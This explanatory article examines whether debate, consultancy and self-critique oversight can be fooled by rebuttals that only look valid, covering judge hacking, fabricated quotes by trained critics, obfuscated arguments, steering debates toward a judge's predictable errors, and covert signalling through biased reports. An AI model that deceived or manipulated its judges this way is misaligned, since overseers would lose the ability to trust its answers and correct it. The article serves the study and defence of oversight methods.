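# Can debate and self-critique oversight be fooled by rebuttals that only look valid?

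## What is this kind of oversight, and what is a rebuttal that only looks valid?

Scalable oversight is the supervision of an AI system on tasks that the supervisor could not judge reliably alone. In one family of methods, which includes debate, critique and recursive review, the supervisor acts as a judge and may be a person or a weaker AI model. Other models propose an answer, attack it and defend it, and the judge reads the exchange before giving a verdict. These methods work only if judges tend to find sound arguments more convincing than unsound ones, but a rebuttal can convince a judge without being sound.

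The need for such help comes from how developers train models. A developer who cannot write down exactly what makes an answer good can have people score the answers and train the model to produce whatever scores well. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers that look good. A tentative answer is also of little use when nobody knows how reliable it is. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* gives the example of asking a model to propose molecules against a new disease.

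*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a training method, arranges tasks by how much the supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. For harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system has to point them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be a mistake, and then something has to point that out too.

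### Who speaks, who sees what, and who decides

In two-sided debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran such debates with people in every role in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge reads a question about a short story and two answers, one right and one wrong, and states how likely each one seems to be right. The debaters have read the story but the judge has not, which is called information asymmetry. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's, then take turns of up to 750 characters, of which 250 may be quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. After each round the judge states new probabilities and either asks for another round or stops.

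The judge scores log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of further rounds the judge asked for. A debater scores log₂ of the probability the judge finally gives to that debater's answer. A judge who stops after two further rounds with 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42. A judge who instead puts 80% on the wrong answer, leaving 20% on the right one, scores about −2.42. The judge therefore does best by reporting honest beliefs, while a debater does best by raising the judge's confidence in the debater's answer, whether or not it is correct.

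Experiments differ in how the debate runs and in what the judge can see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and had both sides write simultaneously in each of three rounds. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. With enough skill, that judge could check a doubtful calculation by redoing it, while a judge who cannot open the story depends on the quotations the debaters choose to show.

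Proposer-critic debate starts from a single answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applies it to competition-style mathematics. The proposer shows a solution, the critic writes a short critique of it, and a weaker model, the judge, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. Each player reasons before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a longer variant, the proposer can answer the critique before the vote.

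Under these terms, a critic gains only when the judge decides against the answer, even if the answer is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) loosens this rule by letting the critic agree or disagree with the proposer and allowing both to win. This makes the critic more like a checker than an advocate.

In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultants the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which the raters cannot tell true from false. This makes consultancy easier for debate to beat, since a model that has to defend an answer it would not endorse gives the judge poor help. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, is the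 fairer comparison. It also resembles how people already use models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

In self-critique, a model criticises its own answer and a person reads both. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on human demonstrations of several linked tasks: answering a question, saying whether an answer has a flaw, writing a critique, saying whether a critique is valid and helpful, and rewriting the answer. In one of their examples, the answer places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique notes that the kingdom is in a video game. The models learn to imitate human critics and are not rewarded for winning. But the critique task requires the model to object to every answer, including perfect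 ones, so a separate validity score has to screen out the unfounded objections.

Recursive critique adds critiques of critiques until the remaining question is easy enough to judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) define the levels in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. A response consists of a worked solution and an answer. A first-order critique takes the question and two responses, compares them, and gives its own reasoning and answer. A second-order critique takes the same question and responses plus two first-order critiques, and higher levels follow the same pattern. Whoever works at the top level sees everything below and decides, and the protocol names no winner among the critics. Each level is meant to be easier than the one below. Reviewing a long proof is hard, but reviewing someone's criticism of it may be manageable if the critic has picked out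 the steps that matter.

### Judging an answer and training a model

Each of these protocols has two different uses. At judging time, someone uses the exchange to decide whether to rely on an answer, and the models do not change. In training, the verdict becomes a reward, and many thousands of verdicts shape what the models write next. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training, after which the model can give its answer without a debate.

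In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a second model judges each output, and its verdict is the reward. This method needs no answer key, but the model being trained can learn to exploit any systematic mistake the judge makes.

An unsound rebuttal that fools the judge at judging time therefore causes one bad decision, but if the same trick keeps working during training, the judge rewards the model for using it and the model uses it more. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

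But much of the published evidence comes from models that were not trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) treat tests of such models as a proxy, and note that the theory of debate guarantees accurate supervision only once training on the judge's signal has converged. A common halfway measure is best-of-*n*, sampling *n* outputs and keeping the one that scores highest. Khan and colleagues had models write up to sixteen versions of an argument and used another model to pick the most persuasive.

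A third use of the word "debate" is outside this subject. In multi-agent debate, several models discuss a problem in turn and settle it by majority vote, with the aim of improving the group's own answer. There is no judge, so no model is rewarded for persuading one. Findings about whether such discussion helps therefore provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise strong debaters.

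### Rebuttals that persuade without being sound

An unsound rebuttal is a reply or critique that persuades even though its claims are false, are irrelevant or do not support its conclusion. An unsound rebuttal that attacks a correct answer is a spurious critique.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains a good example. The researchers scored critiques of short argumentative texts on separate scales, including centrality (whether the critique addresses something important), correctness (whether its claims are true) and strength (whether the attack succeeds). One of the texts is presented as deriving a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought".

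This critique sounds decisive, but the first premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral content comes in with the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. All three raters gave the critique full marks for centrality because it addresses the heart of the matter, but they scored its strength at 0, 0 and 0.1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored its strength at 0.9.

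The critique is also right that the argument fails, and is wrong only about why. Soundness is a property of an argument, so a bad argument can appear on either side of a question. Michael and colleagues report that at least one debater defending the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help. Unsound rebuttals can also be unintentional, since models invent problems by mistake.

Unsound rebuttals take at least five forms, which call for different defences.

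The crudest rebuttals that only look valid rely on invented facts or quotations. For example, a solution says "divide by 3", and the critic objects that it says "divide by 4". When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely made up direct quotes like this or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Software can catch some of these fabrications. The quotation tool that Khan and colleagues gave their debaters marks a passage as verified only if it matches the source text, but a debater can still misrepresent what a genuine quotation means.

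An objection may also be true but irrelevant. Critics in the same training experiments complained that a problem did not specify whether its numbers were real or complex, even though this made no difference to the solution. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar case in philosophy. The objection that utilitarianism struggles with infinite amounts of welfare is serious, but it is nearly irrelevant to someone who has explicitly defended the theory only for finite cases. Checking whether such an objection is true will not reveal the problem, so the judge has to ask what would follow if it were granted.

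A long argument can hide a wrong step. Suppose a critic recalculates a bridge's load over forty lines and reaches a different total because line 27 drops a minus sign. A judge who samples five lines will probably miss the error. Sometimes an opponent can point to line 27. In the harder case, neither debater can find the error, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument in *Debate update*.

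A debater can also shift the meaning of a term. For example, a debater says that "average" pay at a firm has risen, meaning the mean, which a few large bonuses have pulled up. Two turns later, the debater uses the same sentence as evidence that the typical worker earns more. Each use of "average" is defensible on its own, but a higher mean doesn't imply that the typical worker earns more. Barnes and colleagues met this constantly in debates about physics, where 250-character statements let dishonest debaters later claim whatever meaning suited them.

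A misleading selection of true statements may be the hardest of these rebuttals to answer sentence by sentence. For example, if a captain in a story abandons her crew and later comes back for them, a consultant arguing that she betrayed them can quote the departure accurately and leave out the return. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Dishonest debaters in the physics debates often used another method. They broke a problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framework.

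Real rebuttals mix these forms freely.

### One problem, two verdicts

A shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, and later raises the reduced price by 25%. What does the coat cost now?

The proposer's solution is correct. A quarter of $80 is $20, so the cut brings the price to $60. A quarter of $60 is $15, so the rise brings it to $75.

The critic replies that the solution takes the same percentage of two different amounts. It claims that a 25% rise must undo a 25% cut, so the answer is $80. The first point is true but irrelevant, because the problem requires two different amounts, and the claim about undoing the cut is false. But the critique is short and specific, it accurately describes part of the solution, and many people find the symmetry appealing.

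One judge calculates that a quarter of $60 is $15 and approves the answer of $75. Another finds the symmetry convincing and rejects $75, which is a false rejection because the answer is correct. If six of eight votes were false rejections, the scoring that Kenton and colleagues used in 2026 would give the proposer 0.25 for a correct solution and the critic 0.75 for a false rule.

The proposer could instead answer $80, arguing that the two changes cancel. The critic correctly objects that the rise applies to $60. The proposer replies that the critic is taking the same percentage of two different amounts, and the judge approves the $80. This is a false acceptance, the approval of a wrong answer, and it results from the same remark that led the judge to reject a correct solution in the earlier example. Telling either error from a correct verdict requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer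 known from a source other than the judge, which in this case anyone can work out with simple arithmetic.

When a judge must choose between a right answer and a wrong one, accepting the wrong answer also means rejecting the right one. When the judge rules on a single answer, these are separate errors, and the protocol affects which is more likely. In consultancy, the judge hears only arguments for the answer, which makes the judge more likely to accept it. A critic makes the judge more likely to reject the answer, which helps if the answer is wrong but risks an error if it is right.

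Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptance the worse error in a reward signal because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer. This holds for the proposer. But if the critic is also being trained and receives 1 − *r*, a false rejection gives the withheld reward to the critic for a spurious critique.

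## Why was the honest side expected to win?

A false rebuttal that sounds convincing can still lose a debate, because the other side can answer it. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treated this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others, but they had reasons to expect it to be true.

A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent only has to find one place where it fails. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with people, on a website where two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the photograph, but each debater could show the judge one pixel. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar can't agree that it's an eye,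 so they call it a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, so the liar has to invent something else. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. Players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie.

### From a large question to a small one

Debate also spares the judge most of the work. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where to go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would also cover beaches, weather and other destinations, with replies to every point, but the debate follows only one line of argument. If both debaters choose their strongest reply each time, the outcome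 of that line is evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals can guess which is stronger from the final score without understanding the moves.

Counting primes, another of their examples, shows the mechanism. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 100. The judge can add and can check whether a given number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a hundred numbers. The right answer is 25, and Alice says 26. She then has to say how many primes are in each half. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers must be false for them to add up to 26. She says 15 and 11. Bob challenges her count for the upper half, so Alice has to split that half in the same way. After six splits, she is claiming that a single number, say 91, is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13 and rules for Bob.

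If Alice had put the extra prime somewhere else, Bob would have challenged the count there instead. If she had said 25, he would have had no false figure to challenge. For a million numbers, the same procedure takes about twenty divisions.

### What the theorem proves

Irving and colleagues generalised this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *H* stands for a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of work.

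Working alone, *H* can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a model hands it a solution to check, it can also deal with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify, such as large sudoku puzzles. Complexity theorists call this class NP. Now let a second model reply. Alice wins on question *q* if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, if there is an opening statement *x* that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. This class contains everything that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

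A limited judge could therefore supervise debaters who have done exponentially more work. But the theorem lets the designer choose *H* to suit the problem, and it assumes that *H* makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy, and they doubted that every question narrows as neatly as counting does. Counts combine by addition, so a false total must contain a false part. When an answer depends on weighing many pieces of evidence, it is less clear that a dispute about one of them will give the right result.

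### The image experiment

The 2018 paper included one formal experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random nonzero pixels. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

In the debates, two programs saw the whole image. One claimed the true digit and the other claimed a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and could choose which to reveal but not falsify them. The judge then favoured the digit that better fitted the revealed pixels. For each image, the researchers ran a debate for each of the nine false digits and counted a win for the dishonest player if any of them succeeded. The honest player still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

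These figures come from games in which the liar had to name a digit in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge picked, the honest player's share of wins fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

The liar's search also found the judge's weak spots. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread over many digits, but successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player couldn't point to the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

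*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 reworking of the experiment, added the comparison with consultancy that the original lacked. Here the agent proposes an answer, and players reveal four of an image's 36 cells. When the judge did not learn during the experiment, the agent's answers under consultancy became less accurate as the agent got better at optimising, losing between 3.1% and 22.8% depending on the set of images. Accuracy under debate stayed level, but debate's lead over a consultant with no skill at choosing cells never exceeded 2.9%. When the researchers trained the judge on the evidence each protocol produced, debate's advantage disappeared. On MNIST, a trained judge that saw only the cells was right 95.8% of the time under consultancy and at best 92.3% under debate.

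The opponent in these games therefore seems to have usefully protected a naive judge from manipulation, but there is little sign that debate let the judge settle a wider range of questions, as it should under the theorem. The games also relied on pixels, which can't be false in the way sentences can.

### What has to be true

The argument works only if the judge is right about the small claim on which the debate ends. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones where human judgment is reliable. If people misjudge the easier problems, the reduction doesn't help.

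The debaters must also be able to find flaws in each other's arguments. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute, and proposed using the same network for both sides. An equally capable opponent can still miss an error, as happens with obfuscated arguments. However, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the side with the correct answer can earn the higher expected reward even with limited computing power.

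Training also has to reach good play and stay there. Irving and colleagues described a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because there are none to expose, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They also noted that a Go player who is behind will start a risky fight, since a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. A debater with a weak case has the same reason to try a misleading reply. Graded scores from the judge could make such gambles less attractive.

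Finally, the debaters must be free to argue for the truth. In the 2018 game, both may give the same answer, so neither has to deceive the judge. Assigning one debater the wrong answer is a good way to test whether lies lose, but training this way rewards that debater for lying well. A critic whose reward is 1 − *r* has a similar incentive to lie whenever the proposer is right.

### When the judge is predictably wrong

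Irving and colleagues named belief bias as a threat to the first of these conditions. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that debaters can trigger such biases as a tactic to move verdicts towards their own side.

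How much damage a bias does depends on whether debaters can steer towards it. Take the count of primes again, and suppose the judge's only mistake is believing that 91 is prime. She is right about the other 99 numbers, so she would score 99% on a test of randomly chosen numbers. Alice claims there are 26 primes and places the extra one at 91. Bob challenges the range containing the error every time, until the debate reaches 91 and the judge rules for Alice. Alice wins every debate this way, even though Bob plays perfectly.

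An honest Alice who claims 25 also loses, because Bob challenges whichever range contains 91 and the judge rejects the true count. If the judge erred at random on 1% of her checks, a liar would win about one debate in a hundred, but a predictable error on 1% of final claims can decide every debate.

The debater need not intend any of this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training that rewards winning will keep whatever leads to 91, even if the model doesn't represent the judge's error about it.

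*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, formalizes the problem and proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that the human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It therefore lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the judge's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

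With ε at 1%, Bob could overrule the judge on one number in the prime count. Alice could no longer prove that there are exactly 25 primes, because Bob could have 97 struck out, but she could still prove that there are between 24 and 26. An argument therefore works only if its conclusion still holds when some of its steps are overruled.

The problem is that "1% of questions" depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters bring her questions people rarely ask. If most of those fall within the 1% she gets wrong, she will misjudge most of the debaters' questions despite her good record on ordinary ones. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters produce, but they may not know the ordinary distribution, and they have to assume the error rate for either one.

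Readers of the post raised two further objections. The first was about how to measure ε where there are no known answers to compare with. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, an option described in the reply as less than amazing. The second objection was that all the questions bearing on an unusual case might together amount to less than ε. Bob could then overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose even if she were right, so the protection against false acceptance would cause false rejections.

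Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, draws on cognitive science to reach the same diagnosis, that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue for juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Those three consider it crucial to measure a judge's worst-case accuracy, on the claims that an adversarial debater can reach.

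A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. If three jurors each have an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if a debater finds a question that misleads most people, each juror might have a 60% chance of getting it wrong. A jury of three is then wrong 65% of the time, and a jury of seven 71%. Adding jurors makes the verdict worse in this case, and Voudouris warns that aggregation can amplify shared biases in this way. AI jurors seem prone to shared biases, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that taking five votes from one model instead of one barely changed the panel's accuracy.

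### How little the judge has to read

Theoretical work since 2018 has made each of the judge's decisions matter more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge must inspect. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript together, to always reach the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

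The main technique is cross-examination. The disputed computation can be represented as a circuit of simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes about log₂ *s* bits for a circuit of *s* gates, and three more bits for that gate's output and two inputs. The total is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

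Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge who inspects on the order of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the input, can settle exactly the problems that efficient debate can settle at all. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is slightly larger than PSPACE. For an input of a million bits, they put the number of queries at around twenty. This is very good news if human attention is the scarce resource in supervising AI. A reviewer with only one step to check can also spend a day on it.

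The proof assumes, however, that the judge reads every bit correctly, and she reads so few that a single mistake can change the verdict. If she misreads one bit of Bob's pointer, she looks at the wrong gate, finds no error and rules for Alice. If she misreads the gate's output, she may rule against a correct computation. With an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 23 bits, the chance of at least one mistake is about 21%.

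Random errors are easy to fix. Reading each bit three times and taking the majority cuts that 21% to under 1%. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time, which is likely when the "bit" is a human judgement, such as whether a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how including human value judgements would affect the number of queries. Their result means the judge needs to answer few queries, but the verdict still depends on her answering correctly at the one place where Bob sends her.

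### Correct verdicts that still mislead

Even a judge who never errs controls only part of how a debate changes her beliefs. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins with accurate evidence. But that debater also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, and so picks evidence of the danger that also points towards neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and no statement is false, but the judge comes away with a belief about the cause that nobody argued for or had a reason to challenge.

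This differs from a consultant winning a wrong verdict by quoting selectively, which an opponent could answer by supplying what was left out. In the bridge case, doing so gains an opponent nothing, because the cause of the damage isn't in dispute.

Holland and colleagues measured the effect in a mathematical model of debate about a computation with random steps. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the next bit will be 1. If Bob challenges the report, the judge checks it by sampling. Since samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small discrepancies. Alice can use that tolerance to send a signal by nudging every report slightly up if a hidden hypothesis is true and down if it is false.

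A nudge smaller than 1/(16*d*) provably leaves Alice's chance of winning almost unchanged, where *d* depends on how sensitive the computation is to small errors. The information that reaches the judge about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the nudge, until there is nothing left to reveal. In this setting *d* is at least 150, so the nudge has to stay below 1/2400, and it would take something like millions of steps to reveal much. The formal result is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than that it is large. A debater using ordinary language has far more room to steer, because they can choose among whole facts and ways of framing them.

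Holland and colleagues also tested a countermeasure within the model: Bob can challenge a persistent drift across the last *W* reports as well as a single bad report. Because random variation averages out over many reports, a window of 100 exposes steady nudges about a tenth as large as a single report would. If Alice is right and reports without bias, she still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who keeps up a detectable nudge wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge must check the whole window, and the method limits only this way of leaking information. It also needs a list of correct probabilities to measure the drift against, which a debate about a bridge doesn't have.

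### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, in which debate training helps produce an honest system. According to Elasky and colleagues, the case relies on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Holland and colleagues note that it also depends on conditions that must hold in deployment.

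The trusted reward is where systematic error does its harm.

Convergence means that training comes close to optimal play. The 2018 theorem covers only optimal play. Irving and colleagues could only hope that debaters who fall slightly short of it would make honest mistakes rather than deceive deliberately.

Exploration is needed because training can reward only the moves that the models try. Two debaters might fall into a pattern of never exposing each other's errors. Because the game is zero-sum, the first to expose an error would win, and training would then reinforce that move. But if neither ever tries it, the pattern can last. Developers would need evidence that no untried strategy would have earned much more reward, and they do not yet have a proven way to get it.

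The last assumption concerns obfuscated arguments, which could not arise in the prime count because Bob always knew which half contained the false figure.

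## What if neither debater can find the flawed step?

Bob could count the primes himself, but in many arguments the opponent has no such way to find an error. Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two large primes, but nobody is known to have found them. Suppose two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 has any factors besides 1 and itself.

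The honest debater says the number has factors other than 1 and itself. Mathematicians have fast tests that can show a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater runs one of these tests and proves that it is reliable. One part of the proof shows that a preliminary result, L, is true. The other part shows that L implies the test always identifies non-prime numbers correctly.

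The dishonest debater says RSA-2048 has no such factors, then picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims look equally plausible. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could always tell could find the factors. The honest debater therefore has to guess which claim to challenge, and the dishonest debater splits that claim's range and makes the same pair of claims about its parts. After enough guesses, the debate almost certainly reaches a range that contains no factor. The judge then rules for the dishonest debater because the claim about that range is true.

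This is an obfuscated argument: only a few of its steps are flawed, and it is too large to search for them.

### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. If neither debater has any idea which one, each step seems 99% likely to be correct. The honest debater challenges a step at random, so even a judge who never makes mistakes finds the error in only about 1 debate in 100, and the dishonest debater wins the rest. The judge would have to check 50 steps to find the error half the time, and 95 steps to find it 95% of the time.

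A developer could try to catch the liar over many debates instead, since a debater with sound arguments passes every check and the liar passes only 99% of them. But after 100 debates with one check each, the liar still has a 37% chance of never having failed, and that chance doesn't fall below 5% until about 300 debates.

The judge would also have to be wrong less than 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano found this problem when they wrote out honest arguments for physics questions. The arguments already contained about 30 claims when less than half of each was filled in. At the points where the judge had to decide, the two sides' probabilities were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

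Obfuscated arguments are easy to build in principle. A debater can start with a false claim P and any statement Q that neither debater can settle, then replace P with two claims that together imply it, "if Q, then P" and "if that conditional is true, then P". Exactly one of these is false, the first if Q is true and the second if Q is false, so neither debater can tell which. Replacing every claim this way in each of seven rounds, with new unsettled statements each time, turns one false claim into 128 claims, of which 127 are true.

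Barnes and Christiano described how a debater could build an argument like this in ordinary language. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and lend real support to the answer. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those points in the same way. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

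As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The early branches gave no clue where the mistake was, and the only way to find it was to read every claim. The researchers understood the problem and set out to produce it, so their examples show that people can build such arguments but not how often debaters would. They were also less sure that a liar needs obfuscation in a free-form debate, where the liar can also be vague or change the subject.

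### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

A judge can't rely on an informed opponent's claim that a long argument is wrong, because an opponent can make the same claim about a sound argument. In the RSA-2048 debate, for example, the liar can answer the honest proof by saying that one of its steps must be wrong, but that it's hard to say which.

The judge sees much the same thing whether a complicated argument is sound or obfuscated. One debater says the argument probably has no flaw, and the other says it probably has one. The steps the judge checks are all correct in a sound argument and almost all correct in an obfuscated one.

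Suppose past records show that 80% of such disputed arguments were wrong. A judge who rejected them all would be right 80% of the time, but she would also reject every sound one. If developers trained models on her verdicts, opponents would learn to allege a hidden flaw in every argument, and the 80% figure would soon be useless.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because the honest debater can still reply that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so the opponent should have been able to point to any mistake. This reply works only if the honest debater can convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake. An expert may know this from seeing hundreds of similar arguments, but that experience is hard to convey in a debate. The reply can also be wrong, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs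 for years.

Other warning signs don't separate obfuscated arguments from honest ones either. An obfuscated argument doesn't follow the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but neither does an honest expert's argument when the expert has to spell out an intuition for a layperson. Both kinds of argument can also be long and depend on every step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be right unless many steps fail. This was a much weaker result than the 2018 theorem, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. For debaters with realistic limits, they thought debate could handle only a class of problems called MA, roughly those for which a debater can write out a complete proof that the judge can check using random sampling. They believed that many important decisions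 fall outside this class, because experts are often justifiably 90% confident in answers that they couldn't prove to a layperson in any reasonable time.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

Some tricks that resemble obfuscation have a simpler remedy, called cross-examination. For example, a debater might say that "average" pay has risen and later switch between the mean and the median. In cross-examination, the organisers save a copy of the debater when it first makes the claim, and the opponent can later ask the copy which one it meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack, so it can't choose the more convenient answer.

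If the copy answers "the mean", the opponent attacks the step from the mean to the typical worker, and if it answers "the median", the opponent disputes the figure. If copies give different answers, the opponent quotes both to the judge. With a language model, you make a copy by deleting the later messages before asking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same method as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

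According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, this addition in theory extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. But that result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find any flaw once their opponent has committed to an argument.

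Cross-examination therefore does little against obfuscation. The liar in the RSA-2048 debate can commit to X in advance and give the same answer every time, so the story stays consistent. The honest debater still doesn't know which half of it is false.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate drops the idea of exploring a huge argument through only a few of its branches. It is "doubly efficient" because the judge does little work and the honest debater has to do only a feasible amount, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

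In its simplest form, this works like the circuit check. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. In the 100-step argument, Bob has to go through all 100 steps, but the judge checks only the one he names. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that for a task of *T* steps, each honest debater needs work proportional to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements does not depend on *T*.

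The liar in the RSA-2048 debate couldn't win this way, because ruling out every possible factor one by one would take more steps than any computer could write down. The honest debater's test and proof are short.

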